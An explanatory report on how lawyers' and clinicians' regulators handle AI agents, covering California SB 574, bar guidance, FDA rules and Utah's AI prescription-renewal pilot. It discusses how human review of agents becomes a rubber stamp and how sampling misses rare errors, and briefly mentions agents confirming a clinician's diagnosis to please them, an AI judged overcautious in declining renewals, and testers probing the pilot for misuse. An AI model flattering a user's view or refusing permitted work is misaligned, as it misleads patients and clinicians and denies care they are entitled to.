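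The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026) reports that the courts' October guide doesn't require lawyers to disclose AI use, but does require them to verify every citation and document it. *Florida Supreme Court adopts new AI courtroom rules amid rampant misuse* (LaGrone, 2026) reports that the court now requires lawyers, and people who represent themselves, to certify that what they cite exists and is accurate. The State Bar of Wisconsin's *Ethics Watch* explains that a lawyer's signature on a pleading in Florida now serves as that certification. Both approaches are more useful to a judge than a bare notice that AI was used, since they concern whether the citations are right.

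SB 574 doesn't mention agents, but it covers them because it applies to any system that can generate content resembling its training data, and an agent includes such a model. Its verification duties concern the accuracy of "outputs" and "material", which suits text better than actions. For example, an agent that sends an accurate letter to the wrong person has not produced an inaccurate output. The statute's ban on delegation is therefore probably more important for agents than its verification duties.

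### What counts as delegating the practice of law?

The ban is a single sentence: "An attorney shall not delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence." Fraser (2026) argues in *California SB 574* that this sentence could outlaw much of what lawyers now do with AI.

The argument starts from California courts' broad definition of the practice of law. In 1922 a court quoted with approval an 1893 definition that includes legal advice and the preparation of contracts. Later courts exempted clerical work, but treated software as practising law when it made automated, customised suggestions about certain court forms. On these definitions, an agent that drafts a contract or chooses a form is practising law. Fraser points out that the ban has no exception for supervised work, so a lawyer's review would not help. Only clerical tasks would clearly remain permitted, and these cover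 less than the work many lawyers give their staff.

The rest of the statute makes this reading hard to accept. Its next paragraph sets duties for a lawyer who uses generative AI "to assist in the practice of law", and requires the lawyer to verify AI-generated case citations. That requirement would make little sense if AI could not lawfully do legal research. The statute also bars arbitrators, the private judges whom parties choose, from delegating "any part" of their decision-making to AI, wording that legislators could have used for lawyers but did not.

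Lawyers also have settled language for delegation. A comment to Model Rule 5.5, on unauthorised practice, lets them delegate functions to paraprofessionals if they supervise the work and remain responsible for it. The Assembly committee seems to have had a similar distinction in mind before the ban appeared in the bill. Its July analysis described AI systems as "unsuited to practice law unsupervised" because they tend to invent facts. Fraser's complaint about the wording is fair, because the drafters could have avoided the argument by adding "without supervision" to the ban.

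The law firm Farella Braun + Martel expects the ban to do little to deter lawyers from using AI as a tool. That is probably right about tools whose output a lawyer reads, but less clearly right about agents. On the most plausible reading, a lawyer delegates the practice of law when an AI system's legal judgment reaches a client, an opponent or a court before any lawyer has adopted it.

A lease that an agent drafts and a lawyer revises passes this test. But if an agent tells a visitor to the firm's website that the deadline to sue is two years, the firm has probably broken the law, even if the answer is correct, because no lawyer gave it. A harder case is a lawyer who approves an agent's advice letter without reading it. If the firm's log records that the lawyer opened the letter and approved it four seconds later, the State Bar would have decent evidence that the lawyer left the judgment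 to the agent.

Holland & Hart's *Do Lawyers Need an AI Law?* reports that Wayne Stacy of the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology called the statute largely "duplicative" of existing rules. The law firm replies that court rules and ethics opinions vary from place to place and are harder to enforce than a statute. The State Bar had already told lawyers that they cannot delegate professional judgment to AI, but its guidance is advisory.

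The statute may also be easier to break than California's Rule 1.1. One careless act may not violate the rule, but the statute's delegation ban has no such threshold, so one unreviewed piece of legal advice might violate it. According to Captain Compliance, a privacy software company, the State Bar would handle violations of the lawyers' provisions.

Fraser also asks whether the legislature may regulate lawyers' use of AI at all, because courts admit lawyers to practice and issue their conduct rules. In California, that objection is weaker than it may seem, because the legislature has long imposed some duties on lawyers by statute, including the duty to keep clients' secrets.

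### Three rounds of rule amendments

The State Bar's ethics committee is revising the conduct rules. It approved its first proposals on March 13, 2026, according to LawNext, and the comment period closed on May 4.

The State Bar of California's June version replaced the first draft's duty to verify any output with the looser duty of judgment over "all aspects" of technology use, but it kept a strict duty for legal authorities. Before citing an authority to a court, a lawyer would have to make sure that it is not fabricated, misstated or taken out of context. Lawyers would also have to verify authorities they cite to clients and other parties, whereas SB 574's personal verification rule covers only court papers. The broader duty would apply, for example, to a letter demanding payment from a debtor, where an invented case can frighten someone into paying even though no judge sees the letter.

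Comment on the June version closed on August 6. In *Supplemental Public Comment*, Morris (2026) supported that version but asked the committee to limit "all aspects" to material matters and to say explicitly that checking should be proportionate to risk. Morris also asked for an approval framework for agents and for coordination with SB 574. Coordination matters because a lawyer who files an AI-assisted brief in 2027 may have to apply the statute's citation rule, its reasonable-steps duty and the State Bar's guidance to the same page.

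A third round of public comment is open until January 12, 2027, eleven days after SB 574 takes effect. The State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page describes its subject only as "the use of artificial intelligence". Neither of the first two rounds produced a provision on agents, even though the state's Supreme Court had asked the State Bar to consider agents. The Daily Journal noted that the term "agentic AI" did not appear in the first draft. The State Bar instead put its advice on agents in the practical guidance, which its trustees approved in May. Guidance is easier to update as agents change, but a lawyer who ignores it has not necessarily broken a rule.

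According to the State Bar's June summary, the amendments change only the comments to the rules, and comments add no obligations of their own. If the Supreme Court adopts the amendments, the State Bar will still have to show that a lawyer broke the underlying rule.

### Florida, New York and Alabama

According to Robert, Florida's proposed opinion would bar agents from taking depositions, negotiating claims or doing anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgment. California's guidance, by contrast, lets an agent take part in almost any task if a lawyer meaningfully reviews what it does.

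A deposition is an interview of a witness under oath before trial. Singling out depositions and negotiation makes sense because both happen live. Each question depends on the last answer and each offer on the last reply, so a lawyer has no natural pause in which to review the agent's next move. Mistakes are also hard to undo. If an agent offers $80,000 to settle a claim that the client values at $50,000, the other side can accept at once, and the client may be stuck with the deal or have to litigate whether it is binding.

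It is less clear where negotiation begins. If a lawyer decides to offer $50,000 and tells the agent to send that offer, the lawyer has made the judgment and the agent only delivers the message. If the lawyer gives the agent a range and lets it choose each figure, the agent is negotiating. The draft's catch-all for work that calls for a lawyer's judgment is even less clear, because drafting a motion also calls for judgment. Unless the final version explains the phrase, Florida lawyers will face much the same problem that California lawyers face with "the practice of law".

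The draft also recommends telling clients when they are communicating with an AI program and when an agent is recording their conversations with their lawyer.

The New York State Bar Association's guideline 9D covers supervising vendors and automated systems, and 9E, "Agentic AI and Systems Authorized to Act", covers agents. The title of 9E suggests a sensible dividing line, since a system's authority to act matters more than whether its seller calls it an agent. The association wants the guidelines to help keep legal decisions "in human hands" (Katz, *Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers*, 2026). The guidelines do not amend New York's conduct rules (Captain Compliance, *New York Bar Tells Lawyers*, 2026).

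Law360's *Ala. State Bar Sets Guidance For Atty AI Use, Billing* reports that the Alabama State Bar's formal opinion encourages lawyers to use AI but warns them to be open with clients about it and to avoid inflated bills.

How a firm bills affects how well its lawyers check AI output. California lets lawyers charge for time they spend reviewing the output, but not for time that AI saved them, so a firm that bills by the hour is paid for careful review. California's guidance also suggests flat fees as an option, but a firm that charges a flat fee isn't paid more for extra review and so has a reason to skimp on it.

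### Must a lawyer check everything?

Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. A tool made for legal work may need "less independent verification or review", particularly if the lawyer's past experience gives good reason to trust it. In the opinion's example, a lawyer uses a tool to summarise a large set of contracts. If the lawyer has tested the tool by comparing some of its summaries with the contracts and found them accurate, the lawyer need not necessarily read the whole set.

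Mississippi adopted the opinion's text as its Ethics Opinion 267, according to LawSnap's *AI Professional Ethics* (2026). LawSnap also reports that the opinion's allowance for familiar tools has been sharply criticized as contradicting research the ABA itself cited.

Whether lighter checking is enough depends partly on how the work will be used. Suppose a lawyer has 2,000 summaries of a company's contracts, checks 50 at random and finds no errors. If 6 per cent of the summaries were wrong, the chance of finding no errors would be less than 5 per cent (0.94 to the power of 50), so an error rate that high is unlikely. But if 2 per cent were wrong, the chance would be about 36 per cent, and 40 bad summaries would remain in the set. That may be tolerable for a first look at which contracts deserve attention, but not if the client is about to buy the company based on the summaries.

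Sampling is a poor way to check citations. If 2 per cent of an agent's citations were wrong and the errors were independent, about a quarter of motions with 14 citations would contain at least one bad one. A single invented case can do serious harm, and checking a citation takes minutes. At that error rate, California, New York and Florida are right to insist that every citation in a court paper be checked.

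A lawyer can also rely less on familiarity with an agent than with a simpler tool. Checking a sample works when the checked items resemble the unchecked ones, as contract summaries do. An agent's tasks vary much more, so fifty good scheduling emails are little evidence that the agent will respond well the first time an opponent asks for a concession. If the vendor changes the underlying model, the lawyer's experience with the old version also counts for less.

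The opposite rule, to check everything, is hard to apply to an agent that may open hundreds of files and try dozens of searches to produce a two-page memo. One passage of California's guidance calls for review and approval of "all outputs", which would include abandoned searches and discarded drafts. Another calls for judgment about all outputs "used in providing legal services", which leaves them out. The narrower phrase is the better guide, although an abandoned search can matter if it would have turned up the case that defeats the argument.

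LawSnap describes a shift in legal ethics commentary towards what it calls "human-at-the-helm" oversight, in which lawyers set limits before an agent acts instead of inspecting its work afterwards. Limits are the best protection against irreversible actions, but they do much less to ensure accuracy, because an agent can stay within every limit and still misread a contract.

### One day of the law firm's agent

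The table assumes a California law firm on a Monday in January 2027. It applies California's guidance and SB 574, with Florida's draft for the two live tasks. "Approval first" means a lawyer must review the step before it takes effect, and "later review" means a lawyer can check it afterwards. The rules do not name most of these steps, so several entries are judgments about how the rules apply.

| Time | What the agent does | Treatment | Main reason |
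| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7:00 a.m. | Sorts email and enters court deadlines in the calendar | Later review, that morning | The work stays inside the firm, and a lawyer can correct it |
| 8:15 a.m. | Offers an opposing lawyer a new date for a witness interview | Approval first | The reply may commit the client or reveal information |
| 9:00 a.m. | Collects facts about a car crash from a website visitor | Later review, promptly | The visitor may come to believe that the firm has taken the case |
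| 9:10 a.m. | Prepares and sends the visitor an engagement letter | Approval first | The letter may create a client |
| 10:00 a.m. | Summarises 2,000 leases | Later review | A tested sample may be enough for a first sort |
| 11:30 a.m. | Drafts a motion with 14 citations | Approval first | A responsible lawyer must personally verify each citation |
| 1:30 p.m. | Writes to a client about whether to accept a settlement | Approval first | This is legal advice |
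| 2:00 p.m. | Bargains with an insurer over the amount | Barred | Florida's draft forbids it |
| 3:00 p.m. | Questions a witness at a deposition | Barred | Florida's draft forbids it |
| 4:30 p.m. | Answers the court clerk's question about the length of a hearing | Barred unless a lawyer approves the reply | An agent may not communicate with a court autonomously |
| 5:00 p.m. | Files the motion | Approval first | A lawyer must approve the filing and disclose the use of AI |

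The motion takes the most lawyer time. At five minutes each, checking the citations alone takes 70 minutes, and the lawyer still has to judge whether the argument is any good. Most of the other approvals take a minute or two, so people will be tempted to click through them.

The interview date is a close call. If the agent may only offer free slots from a list that a lawyer approved that morning, the lawyer has arguably reviewed the reply in advance. But the opposing lawyer might answer, "Fine, if we get another week for our documents." Accepting that would concede something on the client's behalf, so the agent should stop and pass the message to a lawyer as soon as anything except the date comes up.

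The 2:00 p.m. entry depends on the state. California's guidance doesn't mention negotiation, but bargaining for a client is clearly acting in a representative capacity, so a lawyer there would at least have to review each offer meaningfully. For tasks the firm never wants the agent to do, removing its access is again safer than instructing it not to do them.

The 7:00 a.m. entry may be the most dangerous on the list. A client can lose the whole case because of a wrong deadline, and a calendar entry, unlike a letter, has no recipient who might write back to question it. Yet the rules on agents concentrate on filings, advice and messages that leave the firm, and barely cover calendars.

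## What must a clinician check when an agent drafts, advises or orders?

A clinic that wanted a timetable like the law firm's would have to put it together from the medical boards' short national policy on AI, Medicare regulations, prescribing law and a handful of recent state statutes. Most of these rules call for a clinician to review the agent's work, and the review generally gets stricter as the work gets closer to treatment. Messages to patients are the main exception.

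| Task | Who must review it | Main source of the duty | What approval means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drafting a visit note | The clinician who saw the patient | Medical board policy; Medicare's record rules | The note is an accurate account of the visit |
| Answering a patient's message | In California, a licensed or certified provider, unless the message carries an AI notice | AB 3030; the standard of care | A provider has read the message |
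| Recommending a diagnosis or treatment | The treating clinician | Medical board policy; Texas SB 1188 | The clinician has reasons for the decision |
| Placing an order or refill | A clinician with authority to prescribe | State prescribing law; federal drug and Medicare rules | The treatment suits this patient now |

### The physician stays responsible

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), the boards' national association, does not itself license or discipline anyone, as its lawyer Sherman (2026) notes in *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026*. Its policies therefore persuade boards without binding them, much as ethics opinions do with lawyers.

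Under FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), the physician is "ultimately responsible" for using AI and should answer for any harm that results. Read literally, that is stricter than negligence law, under which a physician is liable only if careless. But under the policy, the degree of accountability also depends on the tool's risk, which generally rises as its work more closely resembles the practice of medicine. A board would therefore probably still look for something the physician did wrong.

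According to *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors* (Payne, 2024), the physician is responsible even if a hospital or another employer supplied the AI. The New Mexico Medical Board's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2024) likewise sets expectations for licensees "regardless of who introduces AI into the practice". This is hard on an employed physician who had no say in the purchase, and boards can do little about the employer because their authority is over licensees.

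The FSMB's 2024 policy is still in its *Public Policy Compendium*, but it deals mainly with tools that advise a physician. In May 2026 the FSMB set up a workgroup to draft recommendations or model guidelines, with an emphasis on AI that works with little or no direct supervision. *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026) lists risks that include "autonomous or agentic AI" doing things that may count as practising medicine.

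In June 2026, delegates of the American Medical Association (AMA) voted to lobby for legal limits on autonomous and semiautonomous AI, including AI that diagnoses, prescribes or manages care. Henry (2026) reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that the limits would require such tools to work at the treating physician's direction and to have auditable data showing that they are safe and effective. These are lobbying goals and do not bind physicians.

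### Notes

Under Medicare's conditions for hospitals, the person responsible for a service must authenticate the record of it, on paper or electronically. Medicare's guidance on signatures treats human and AI scribes alike. The clinician signs the note but need not record who or what wrote it.

Under Medicare's instructions to hospital inspectors, clinicians cannot authenticate an entry before they can see it, and an entry does not count as authenticated just because nobody rejected it by a deadline. An agent that files its notes after 24 hours without an objection therefore produces records that no one has vouched for. The instructions cover hospitals, but a clinic would be wise to follow them too.

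The clinician who was in the room has to review the ambient scribe's note. Suppose the scribe writes "lungs clear" because most notes for this kind of visit contain the phrase, although the physician never listened to the patient's chest. A colleague reading the note would notice nothing odd. The next physician may rely on an examination that did not happen, and the clinic may bill for it.

Omissions are harder to catch than false statements. If the patient mentioned dizziness while leaving and the scribe omitted it, the physician has to remember the remark, because nothing in the draft will remind them. A physician who signs right after the visit is much more likely to remember it than one who signs twenty notes that evening.

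The FSMB reports that inadequate records were the basis for 6 per cent of boards' disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019, before AI scribes were common. Under its policy, physicians must still review records made with AI for accuracy. The AMA's June policy on AI-written notes is milder and "highly" recommends training before anyone uses AI in the medical record, including training on the harm a generated document can cause.

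### Messages

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, covers health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters. Each message must carry a notice that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human provider. If a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message, the sender can leave out the notice. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt.

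The law therefore lets a clinic either review a message or label it. In the earlier example, the clinic's agent told a patient with dizziness to drink more water. That reply would satisfy AB 3030 if it carried a notice, even though no one had read it.

An agent's reply to a patient might still break other rules even if it carries the notice AB 3030 requires. The Medical Board of California tells practices that medical assistants may not triage patients by telephone, because the law does not let them interpret symptoms. An assistant who read a patient's message about dizziness could pass it to a nurse but could not decide that the dizziness was harmless. An agent has no licence either, and it would be strange if adding a notice let it make that decision. AB 3030 is a disclosure law, and the better reading is that it does not change who may give medical advice.

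A second California statute, AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars developers and clinics from presenting an agent with titles or phrases that imply that a licensed human is providing the care or advice. An agent that signs its replies "Nurse Amy" would clearly violate this. The rule is harder to apply to an agent that writes "we looked at your results and we're not worried", where a patient would naturally assume that "we" includes a clinician.

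Illinois went further for therapy with a law enacted in August 2025. A licensed therapist may use AI for administrative work and some kinds of support, but may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients, and must review and approve any treatment plan it generates. So a therapist could use an agent to reschedule a session, but not to answer a client who writes about a panic attack. Adding a notice or approving the agent's general instructions in advance would not make that reply lawful.

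### Diagnosis and treatment

When AI recommends a diagnosis or treatment, the FSMB expects the physician to have reasons for following or rejecting it. Following the recommendation without a rationale "may not be within the standard of care", even if the patient does well. Under malpractice law, by contrast, a patient who was not harmed usually has no claim.

Suppose the agent attributes the dizziness to dehydration and the physician agrees. "She has been vomiting for two days and her blood pressure drops when she stands up" is a rationale for agreeing, whereas "The agent suggested it" is not. The first also shows that the physician considered whether the dose was too high.

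Under the policy, a physician who follows the AI should be prepared to give reasons, while one who departs from it should write the reasons down and be ready to defend them if the patient does badly. In either case, the record must show how the physician used the output. The extra paperwork for disagreeing slightly encourages busy physicians to accept whatever the agent proposes, which is the opposite of what the FSMB wants.

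Some systems are too complex for anyone to explain step by step. The FSMB would not forbid them, but it expects the physician to offer a reasonable interpretation of how the tool reached its output and to explain why following it met the standard of care. The second explanation is much more useful, because a physician can defend a treatment from the patient's symptoms and the medical literature without knowing how the software works.

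Texas put a version of the duty into statute with SB 1188, in force since September 2025. Practitioners may use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment from a patient's record if they act within the scope of their licence, no other law forbids that use, and they review every record created with AI to the Texas Medical Board's standards. They must also tell patients about the AI. Unlike the FSMB, Texas does not require physicians to give their reasons.

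When a physician uses a second agent to check a diagnosis, it is safer to give the agent only the findings and compare its answer with the diagnosis than to ask whether the diagnosis is right. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a 2026 online book, warns that an agent may confirm a clinician's tentative diagnosis because the clinician proposed it.

### When is the software a medical device?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that diagnoses or treats disease as a medical device, and its makers may need to show that it is safe and effective before they sell it. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians. To qualify, a software function must meet four conditions:

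1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on the software.

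The fourth condition matters most for AI. A physician has very little to review if software shows only "high risk: 0.81", but if it suggests a lower dose, shows the last three blood pressure readings and links to the guideline, the physician can use them to reach the same conclusion or a different one. A language model can also produce a plausible explanation after the fact that may not be the real basis for its recommendation, so the readings and the guideline are more useful to a reviewer than the text that connects them.

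Clinicians need time as well as information to review a recommendation independently. The FDA's 2022 guidance excluded software for time-critical decisions from the exemption, partly because people under time pressure are more prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is evidence against it. In January 2026 the agency loosened other parts of that guidance, such as its treatment of some software that offers a single recommendation because only one option is clinically appropriate, but it could not remove the requirement of independent review, which is in the statute.

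An agent that acts has trouble meeting the third and fourth conditions. If it changes a dose itself, it has not made a recommendation to a professional or left the professional a decision to review. On the most natural reading, the exemption does not cover that action. Losing the exemption does not automatically make every action a device function. Booking a blood test at a time the patient chose is clerical, for example, unlike choosing the dose.

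The software's legal status also depends on who receives its output. A draft reply about dizziness may qualify as a recommendation to a professional if it goes to a physician, but it fails the third condition if the agent sends it straight to the patient. A clinic that switches off an approval step to save time may therefore change the software's legal status, and the vendor may have sold the product on the assumption that the step would stay on.

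The case is less clear when an agent queues a refill and a physician approves it. Formally, the queued refill is a recommendation. But if the vendor advertises that physicians can approve forty refills in two minutes, that is decent evidence that the vendor intends them to rely on the software.

The Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI Task Force Summary Report and Recommendations* (2026) finds no national policy or governance structure for AI that is not a medical device and so falls outside FDA regulation, even though some of this AI has clinical uses. For these tools, the physician's review may be the only check the law requires.

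### Orders and refills

Signing an order starts an action, unlike signing a note, which confirms something that has already happened. State law reserves prescribing to certain licensed professionals, and Medicare requires hospitals to ensure that the ordering practitioner, or another practitioner responsible for the patient, promptly authenticates every order.

Federal rules are strictest for controlled substances, such as opioids and many sedatives. Someone else may enter the details of an electronic prescription, but only the registered practitioner may sign it, using two separate proofs of identity, such as a password and a physical token. The practitioner may not share these. An agent can therefore prepare a prescription for a sleeping pill, but a physician who gives the agent the password and token to send it breaks the rule, even if the prescription is medically correct.

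For the blood pressure tablets in the earlier example, the prescriber has to judge whether the drug and dose still suit the patient, not just whether the request matches the last prescription. The physician who approved her refill along with forty others could not make that judgment without seeing her message about dizziness. The design of the queue mattered more here than the physician's diligence, because the agent had read the message and the clinic could have set it up to show the message beside the refill.

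Many clinics already let nurses or pharmacists renew routine prescriptions under a written protocol. A physician approves the conditions once, such as a visit in the past year and a recent kidney test, and the nurse or pharmacist applies them. An agent could apply most of those conditions reliably, but clinics also rely on the nurse or pharmacist to notice problems the conditions don't cover.

### How is an agent different from a nurse?

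State law defines a licensed nurse's scope of practice, the work a nurse may do. A physician assistant can diagnose and prescribe, though most states require some form of agreement with a physician. Both have duties of their own. A nurse who receives an order for ten times the usual dose must question it, and the nursing board can discipline a nurse who does not.

An agent can also question an order, and it may be better than a tired nurse at spotting a wrong dose. But when an agent makes a mistake, the medical board can discipline only the physician, whereas after a nurse's mistake a board can consider whether the nurse or the physician was at fault.

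A nurse's licence also saves the supervising physician work. One part of the nursing regulators' five-part check is whether the helper is the right person for the task, and the licence establishes much of that. For an agent, the clinic needs evidence of how well it does each task.

Delegation statutes may not cover agents. Texas lets a physician delegate medical acts to a "qualified and properly trained person" and holds the physician responsible for what that person does. As with the lawyers' Rule 5.3, it is hard to read "person" as including software. A Texas physician who lets an agent adjust doses would probably do better to argue that the agent is the physician's instrument, but that argument gets weaker the less the physician is involved in each dose.

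By November 2026 the AMA had adopted a policy against licensing AI agents, and the headline of its *Who can be licensed as a physician?* answers "Not AI". The policy followed a March proposal within the AMA, *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), which called for model legislation to stop the FSMB from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". In June the delegates asked for a study of licensing.

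The AMA has also begun to describe what might replace a licence. In October it issued a framework for agentic AI (Gleeson, 2026, *American Medical Association rolls out governance framework for agentic AI solutions*). Its main principle is that AI must earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026, *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*). This seems a better model than a licence in at least one respect. A licence covers a whole profession, while evidence can support an agent's authority to renew prescriptions for blood pressure tablets without supporting its authority to start a patient on them.

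### Is signing hundreds of drafts supervision?

A physician might receive 20 draft notes, 90 draft messages and 40 refills in a day. Checking all 150 items would take 50 minutes at 20 seconds each, or five hours at two minutes each. The clinic bought the agent to save time, so it will probably plan for closer to 20 seconds per item.

Critics say that a signature given at that speed is a formality. Having a person approve what an AI system does is usually called "human-in-the-loop", which *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* similarly calls a "compliance phrase" in health care.

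In the best-known example, from insurance, ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used an algorithm to help deny more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account of how its system worked. Doctors had signed off on the denials, so a rule requiring only a doctor's approval would not have prevented them.

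California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is more demanding. Only a physician or another competent licensed professional may deny, delay or modify care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. That person must consider the patient's history and circumstances and the treating clinician's recommendation, which nobody could do in 1.2 seconds. AI may still help, and the law doesn't stop an insurer from approving care automatically. In its June 2026 policy, the AMA also opposes AI as a substitute for physician review of coverage.

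A physician who has 50 minutes to review 150 items will skim them, whatever the penalty. Requiring a signature settles who answers for the work, which gives the physician a reason to read it but no more time to do so. Physicians were signing stacks of refills and other people's notes under similar conditions long before AI. The FSMB's policy treats a failure to apply human judgment to any AI output as a violation of professional duty. That standard already puts the physician who skims in breach, but not the clinic that set the pace.

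Organisations therefore have to take some of the responsibility. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, issued guidance in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. They recommend that health care organisations set up formal oversight of AI, train staff, assess risk and bias, continue to monitor AI tools once they are in use, and report safety problems confidentially. The guidance is voluntary, but the Joint Commission can influence a hospital's staffing and workflow in ways that a medical board cannot.

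States could also cap how many approvals a clinician may give per hour. Some already cap how many physician assistants one physician may supervise at a time, on the theory that a physician's attention is limited. Capping the number of agents would be pointless, because one agent can do the work of fifty. A clinic could start with high-risk items, for example by barring bulk approval of refills for patients who have reported a new symptom.

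A physician's review may not be worth much even when it is careful. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) describes an article arguing that generative AI "rivals or outperforms" doctors at five tasks, including diagnosis and choosing treatment, and that relying on AI threatens doctors' skills. If both claims are right, review will get less useful every year. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, answered that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine, which Whyte called "an art". That answer is reasonable for a decision about surgery but weak for a routine refill, which is mostly a checklist. Utah is already testing AI prescription renewals, over the objections of its medical licensing board and of the 11 organisations behind Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026).

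## Can a regulator let an agent act without a professional checking each step?

Utah has signed an agreement that would eventually let an AI agent renew prescriptions before a doctor reviews them, but in August 2026 doctors were still checking every one. In England, the solicitors' regulator has authorised a law firm whose AI system chases debts and prepares court claims, on condition that the client approves each step. Both regulators chose a narrow task and kept a licensed person answerable for the work.

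### What Utah waived

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The Utah Code lets the office sign agreements that allow a company to use AI despite a law or rule that might otherwise prevent it. Doctronic, which runs a health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors, signed one in October 2025, and the state announced it in January 2026. The terms are in the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all the parties signed although its title still includes the word "Draft".

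A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The system checks the label against dispensing records in the Surescripts network, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If the case fits the guidelines, the system approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days; otherwise, it passes the case to a physician. The system may not start a drug or change a dose. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to one. The patient with dizziness in the earlier example should therefore reach a physician if she mentions it when the system asks.

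In the waiver, the state's licensing division makes two main promises. It will not treat these renewals as unlicensed practice, and it will not discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber, as long as that physician does not deal directly with the patient or another provider. This favors physicians who stay uninvolved, since one who telephones a patient to check something seems to lose the protection. Patients can still sue, and federal law still applies.

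The list of about 190 drugs covers common long-term treatments, such as those for blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and leaves out controlled substances and injections. It also leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Yet the memo proposes blood tests for patients who take chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug on the list, or certain blood thinners. It also proposes removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug. The office has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a headache drug, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Clinicians had reviewed the list before launch and evidently missed some problems.

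### From every renewal to a sample

The agreement reduces physician review in three stages. For the first 250 patients, a physician checks each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician checks each renewal afterwards. After that, physicians review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

The office later changed the first threshold so that each group of drugs needs its own 250 prescriptions and the office's approval before it moves to the next stage. This is an improvement, because 250 good renewals of allergy tablets provide very little evidence about blood thinners. But 250 is still a small sample, and even if reviewers found no serious errors in it, the true rate of such errors could plausibly be as high as 1.2 per cent.

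Sampling is good at finding a fault that affects many patients. Suppose the system handles 2,000 renewals a month and an update makes it mishandle 5 per cent of them. A 10 per cent sample would contain about ten of the bad renewals, and reviewers would probably notice the pattern. Sampling is worse at finding rare errors. If only ten of the 2,000 renewals were dangerous, a 10 per cent sample would miss all ten about 35 per cent of the time, and a 5 per cent sample would miss them about 60 per cent of the time. Even when a monthly review catches an error, the patient may already have taken a month's tablets. So sampling can protect future patients from a faulty system, but it does little for the patient whose renewal was wrong, who depends on the system's own questions and on the pharmacist.

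### Results so far

Doctronic's physicians reviewed the first five months of renewals, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the figures. The system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second looked at the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97 per cent of cases.

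The 97 per cent figure is biased in the AI's favour because the second physician saw only cases that the first had doubts about, and so could approve a renewal that the first had doubted but not reverse one that the first had accepted. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides prepared for the state's medical board, offers a fairer comparison, in which clinicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. It also reports that an outside evaluation has begun, which matters because the published figures come from the company's own doctors.

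Reviewers thought the system was too cautious in 31 per cent of the cases it declined to renew. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That may be sensible, but the tuned system would not be exactly the one the physicians tested.

Doctronic's best-known figure, a 99.2 per cent match with clinicians, is weaker evidence than it sounds because it measures agreement on treatment plans in 500 urgent-care visits rather than in renewals. In the same study, the system's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 per cent of cases.

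About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported that outside testers had found potential vulnerabilities when they tried to misuse the system. The office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely and that hard stops prevented unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances. No one had reported a serious safety incident by then, but the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

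### Who answers for a bad renewal?

Every prescription carries a physician's name and licence, and the office's FAQ describes that physician as accountable and says the licensing standards for such professionals are "untouched". That seems to conflict with the signed agreement, in which the licensing division agrees not to discipline a physician who only lends their name. The physician can still be sued for malpractice.

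The company must either carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or self-insure, which means paying claims from its own money. A self-insured company can pay claims only if it has enough money. Doctronic officials told Medical Economics (2026) that the company has a policy that explicitly covers its AI system.

Even so, the company said in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. In its May memo, the office proposed deleting the first clause and not applying the cap to renewals. The office now states in its FAQ that companies in the programme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. The state had reviewed the safety plan before launch, but it did not propose fixing the liability terms until months after patients had begun to use the system.

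### The medical board's objection and the state's answer

On April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgment about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who renew without that judgment may stay on outdated treatment for years. The American College of Physicians also objected to AI approving renewals without a physician's review at the time of renewal.

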